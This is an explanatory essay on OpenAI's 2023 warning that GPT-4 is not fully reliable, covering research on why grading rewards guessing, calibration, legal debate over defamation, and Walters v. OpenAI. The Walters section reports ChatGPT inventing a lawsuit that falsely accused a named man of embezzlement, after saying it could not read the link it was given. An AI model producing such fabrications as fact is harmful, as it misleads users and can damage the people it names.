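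p − k × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > k ÷ (1 + k)

With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. A penalty of one point sets the threshold at 50%, three points at 75% and nine points at 90%. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of two points for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives three.)

By the same arithmetic, if GPT-4 had answered every multiple-choice question on the bar exam with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would have earned about 51 points per hundred questions. With a three-point penalty, it would have earned about 3, barely more than a blank paper. It could have scored higher by skipping the questions it was likely to get wrong, but the bar exam does not test whether it can identify them.

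GPT-4's result on the AMC 10, an American school mathematics competition, shows how much always answering can lower a score when blanks earn credit. The exam has 25 questions and gives 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and nothing for an error. A blank paper therefore scores 37.5, while GPT-4 scored 30. The result does not show that GPT-4 would have refused to leave a question blank, because OpenAI extracted an answer letter from each response.

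Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the tests that developers already compete on, and stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. They argue that an extra hallucination test would do less, because a cautious model would still score worse on all the others. Stating the threshold also lets testers check whether a model answers less often as the penalty rises.

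### Confidence after post-training

A model can skip the right questions only if it is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. A model that is 80% confident in answers that are right only half the time would answer anyway and lose an average of one point per question.

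OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The company compared the probabilities the model assigned to the four options in each question with how often those options were correct. The two matched closely before post-training but significantly less well afterwards.

GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after it on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI used for the comparison. After post-training, the model was worse at judging its own answers, but a buyer who looked only at exam results could not have known this.

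These findings fit the theory of Kalai and colleagues, who reprint OpenAI's calibration charts. They argue that predicting text tends to produce good calibration, and that later training can undo it. But the charts do not show that exam grading caused the decline in calibration. The human raters whose scores guided post-training may have preferred confident answers. Although post-training hurt calibration, it greatly improved GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods.

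The paper acknowledges that its theory has limits. The theory treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is mostly invented. It also allows only two responses to uncertainty, answering or saying "I don't know", although people also hedge, leave out details or ask a question. Giving a model access to a search engine reduces hallucination, but the incentive to guess remains when the search finds nothing useful.

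Another difficulty is how to define truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counts a statement as true only if it appears in the documents a model learns from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but still assumes that the training text contains no errors. This affects the account of how hallucinations begin more than the argument about grading, which needs only a test with known answers.

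Kalai and colleagues show that current grading rewards guessing, but they did not test their proposed remedy by training or ranking models under the new rules to see whether hallucinations fell. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the remedy depends mainly on the people who run tests and leaderboards. OpenAI could also have acted on its own by publishing GPT-4's error rate beside the bar exam percentile it chose to put in its opening paragraph in March 2023.

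## How the warning was used later

In the week of GPT-4's launch, Gary Marcus, a scientist and sceptic of current AI, used OpenAI's account of the model's limitations against the company. In a post that Communications of the ACM republished, he called GPT-4 both "amazing" and "a failure". He praised its results on tests such as the LSAT, but argued that it solved none of the core problems of truthfulness and reliability he had described a year earlier in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He wrote that OpenAI's limitations section "in some ways reads like a reprise" of that essay.

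OpenAI had written that GPT-4 had similar limitations to earlier models, which is close to Marcus's claim that "the limits remain more or less the same". But Marcus also took those limits as evidence against scaling, the idea that larger models trained on more data will keep overcoming such problems. OpenAI's admission supports that argument much less, because GPT-4 also scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 on factuality. Marcus called the improvement quantitative rather than qualitative, but a supporter of scaling could accept that description and still expect the errors to keep falling.

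Marcus also objected that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data. Without those details, outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from scale, so the model is weak evidence for either side.

### Quotations in research

Other writers quoted the warning to justify using GPT-4 with precautions. In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025), Bina, Luong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate 13 local climate and sustainability policies, such as green roofs and plastic bag bans, from 1 to 10 on 11 criteria. They wanted a first set of scores that local governments could debate and correct. They quote the warning in full twice, along with OpenAI's advice to take great care.

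Bina and colleagues describe the source less accurately. They call the technical report an "extensive study of hallucination in GPT-4", but it is a general account of the model's abilities and limitations, and its main factuality chart covers nine subjects. They acknowledge that none of the nine matches their own criteria, yet consider it prudent to presume similar performance. This presumption is doubtful because OpenAI compared GPT-4's answers with reference answers, and there is no reference answer for how much a green roof strengthens a community.

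Bina and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that their task is probably closer to one in a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues, who asked chatbots to find references for medical reviews. GPT-4 made up 34 of its 119 references (28.6%), compared with 39.6% for GPT-3.5.

They conclude that GPT-4's scores are usable as a starting point if people vet them. As a check, they compared GPT-4's policy ranking with one based on scores from members of their own research group, mostly students, and found rough agreement. The human scorers were informed but not expert, so the agreement shows that GPT-4's ranking was plausible but doesn't establish that it was correct.

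An example in the paper shows why vetting matters. GPT-4 rated a ban on petrol leaf blowers 6 out of 10 for helping communities adapt to climate change and 4 to 5 for reducing emissions, but the paper's table of GPT-4's scores lists 5 for adaptation and 9 for emissions. The cause could be a copying mistake or a different run of the model. Either way, someone using the table would see a policy of modest benefit rated as one of the best for cutting emissions.

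*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, misquotes the warning as saying that GPT-4 "may still make reasoning errors and is not fully reliable". These words match neither the full warning nor the milder version in the technical report's introduction. They omit hallucination, and the survey applies them to long chains of reasoning, whereas OpenAI's warning was general. A reader could conclude that GPT-4 was unreliable only on problems with many steps.

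In their survey, Afridi and colleagues use GPT-4's stated limitations as a baseline for comparison with GPT-5. They note that OpenAI reports lower hallucination rates for GPT-5 but does not claim to have solved the problem. They also distinguish hallucination from what they call factual instability, in which a model answers a question correctly when asked one way and wrongly when asked another. A model with a lower average hallucination rate can therefore still be unreliable on a particular question.

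### Volokh's argument that disclaimers do not prevent liability

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh examined whether AI companies are liable under American defamation law when their programs falsely accuse people of crimes, sometimes citing made-up quotations and newspaper articles. A warning gives a researcher reason to check the output, but the accused person has no chance to do so because someone else is reading the answer.

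Volokh argued that companies should warn users about errors, but that warnings do not make the companies immune from liability. His article, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, gives two reasons. First, users who accept a disclaimer may give up their own right to sue, but they cannot give up the rights of the person accused. Second, a false accusation can be defamatory even if the speaker admits it may be wrong. A newspaper that calls someone a child molester cannot escape liability by adding that the claim "might be inaccurate". Someone who repeats a rumour can likewise be liable even if they identify it as a rumour.

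The law protects some people who repeat doubtful claims. For example, someone may warn a friend about a rumour that an employee is a thief, and some courts protect neutral reporting of serious charges that a responsible organisation makes against a public figure. Volokh argued that these exceptions would be unnecessary if admitting doubt were enough to avoid liability. Labelling a text as fiction may also prevent liability, because readers then do not take it as a factual claim. But AI companies do not describe their chatbots as fiction generators, and Volokh thought doing so would be "a poor business model".

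In another 2023 blog post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk*, Volokh argued that OpenAI's promotion of GPT-4's bar exam and SAT results would probably lead reasonable readers to see the model as "generally fairly reliable". He quoted the argument about overreliance from OpenAI's own safety analysis, rather than the reliability warning, to show why readers might believe a false accusation.

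Volokh offered no survey of what readers believed, so the effect of the scores is an assumption. The assumption is reasonable, because a high score can persuade people to trust a model even if it isn't good evidence of reliability.

A public figure who sues for defamation must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Volokh tentatively argued that a company might meet this standard if it refused to act after someone reported a particular false output. He also responded on The Volokh Conspiracy to the objection that blocking such outputs is too difficult. He argued that a company might have to show that it could build a system that performs at nearly the 90th percentile on the bar exam, but could not check whether an output linked a named person to an embezzlement conviction. He allowed that the company might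 instead show that any filter would block too much and miss too much.

John Goldberg, a Harvard expert on the law of civil wrongs, found most of Volokh's analysis persuasive. In comments that Volokh reprinted in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Goldberg agreed that AI companies are much more exposed to defamation claims than traditional platforms such as Google, but he thought their prospects "in some ways less grim" than Volokh did.

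### Walters v. OpenAI

A court in Georgia considered OpenAI's warnings in a case about an embezzlement claim that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, not GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). On 3 May 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist and board member of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, wanted a summary of a lawsuit the foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. He first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately.

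Riehl then opened a new conversation and supplied only a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. When Riehl entered the link again, it produced a summary anyway, which described embezzlement at the foundation. After another attempt, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and friend of Riehl's, and described him as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer. Walters had never held either post. ChatGPT also supplied the full text of a complaint in a nonexistent case, with the number of an unrelated case.

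The two conversations illustrate OpenAI's advice about grounding a model in additional context, since the model did well when it had the text and invented a lawsuit when it did not. The next day, Riehl and Walters entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the accusation, and OpenAI cited this in its favour. But OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) acknowledges that ChatGPT then described "a wholly different putative lawsuit with different parties", so the model had still not summarised the real case.

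Walters sued in June 2023. OpenAI's defence relied heavily on warnings, but the GPT-4 reliability warning was not among those it listed in its statement of facts. These were the main ones:

| Where the warning appeared | What OpenAI told users |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch announcement | It "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" |
| Log-in notice | It may "occasionally generate misleading or incorrect information" |
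| Terms of Use | Output may not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts", so users should evaluate its accuracy |
| Below the text box | It "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" |

The Terms of Use were dated 14 March 2023, the day GPT-4 launched. In its earlier motion, OpenAI also quoted its terms' instruction to users not to rely on its models "as a sole source of legal advice".

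The court denied that earlier motion in January 2024, so the case continued until both sides had gathered evidence. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025 (Thyagarajan, 2025, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three grounds for the decision, any one of which would have defeated the claim.

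The court's first reason was that the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of "actual facts". Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) lists the warnings that the court noted: ChatGPT's statements that it could not access the internet and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, and OpenAI's disclaimers, including the one in the Terms of Use. The list does not include OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 "still is not fully reliable".

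The court also noted that Riehl had previously seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional responses" and had received "repeated disclaimers warning that mistaken output was a real possibility", in a passage Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Riehl had the real complaint, searched for the accusation and found nothing, and knew within about 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made it up.

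The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the system would make things up. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took, and that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. It also found that Walters was a public figure and that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors and warn users, and Walters did not rebut this.

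The third was damages. Walters conceded that the output had caused no actual harm. He had also never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which ruled out punitive damages.

### Warnings as evidence of knowledge

Walters had tried to use the warnings against OpenAI. His lawyers argued in Walters (2025), *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, that a company that constantly tells users its product makes false statements must know that it is spreading them. They compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not", and wrote that libel law would be very different if "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough to avoid liability. They also cited Sam Altman's public remark that he probably trusts ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else does.

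The weakness of this argument is that knowing a system makes mistakes is different from knowing that a particular statement is false. OpenAI's lawyers argued that actual malice requires the second kind of knowledge, and that nobody at the company had seen the output about Walters before Riehl did. Volokh's proposal avoids this problem because it requires someone to tell the company about a specific falsehood. Walters did not contact OpenAI about the error before suing, so the case did not test that proposal.

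The ruling conflicts with Volokh's view that warnings do not stop a statement from being defamatory, but it is unclear how far. Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. An employer who asked ChatGPT about a job applicant might see the same warning below the text box, have no document to compare with the answer, and reject the applicant without checking. The applicant could then show both a reader who believed the accusation and a real loss.

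Goldman, a law professor who considered the lawsuit hopeless, cautioned that, for this reason, the opinion offers only limited guidance. He added that if OpenAI's disclaimers alone can defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind have little future. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that the outcome encourages AI companies to be open about their products' limitations. The outcome may also encourage them to rely on general warnings, which cost much less than preventing errors. The case involved GPT-3.5 and no dispute about benchmark results, so it left open whether advertising a high exam score weakens a warning.

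### Whether the warning still applies

In June 2023 Fortune quoted Altman as predicting that OpenAI would get hallucination to "a much, much better place" in a year and a half to two years, according to Walters's brief. That period ended between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI's system cards for three models released in early 2025 show how often they gave wrong answers on two of its tests:

| Model | Release | SimpleQA | PersonQA |
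|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 37% | 19% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 51% | 33% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 79% | 48% |

SimpleQA contains short factual questions, each with one correct answer, which OpenAI chose partly because GPT-4 had trouble with them. PersonQA contains factual questions about real people. Both tests are narrow, so their results don't show how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use, and a model that can search the web may do much better on such questions.

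Newer models did not always hallucinate less. OpenAI designed o3 to reason through problems before answering, yet the model hallucinated on 33% of PersonQA questions, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. It also answered more of them correctly, 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. Kalai and colleagues described the same trade-off in their account of guessing.

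In March 2026 OpenAI reported a 33% reduction in factual errors for GPT-5.4. Like the "40% higher" score it announced for GPT-4, this figure is relative. A drop from 30 errors per 100 claims to 20 would be the same improvement as a drop from 3 to 2, although the second model would need far less checking. In both cases two-thirds of the errors would remain, so "not fully reliable" would still be accurate.

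GPT-4's error rates are now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI removed the model from its API in October 2026. OpenAI also replaced the warning below ChatGPT's text box, which had mentioned "people, places, or facts", with a shorter one saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and advising users to check important information. Terms that took effect in early 2024 tell users not to treat its output as their only source of factual information, extending earlier advice about legal questions to all subjects.

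The newer line is better than the 2023 warning in one respect, because it gives users an instruction where they type. But it no longer specifies what kind of mistake to expect. "Mistakes" could mean anything from a misspelled name to an invented lawsuit, whereas readers who knew the term "hallucinates" could tell from the 2023 warning that the model might make something up.
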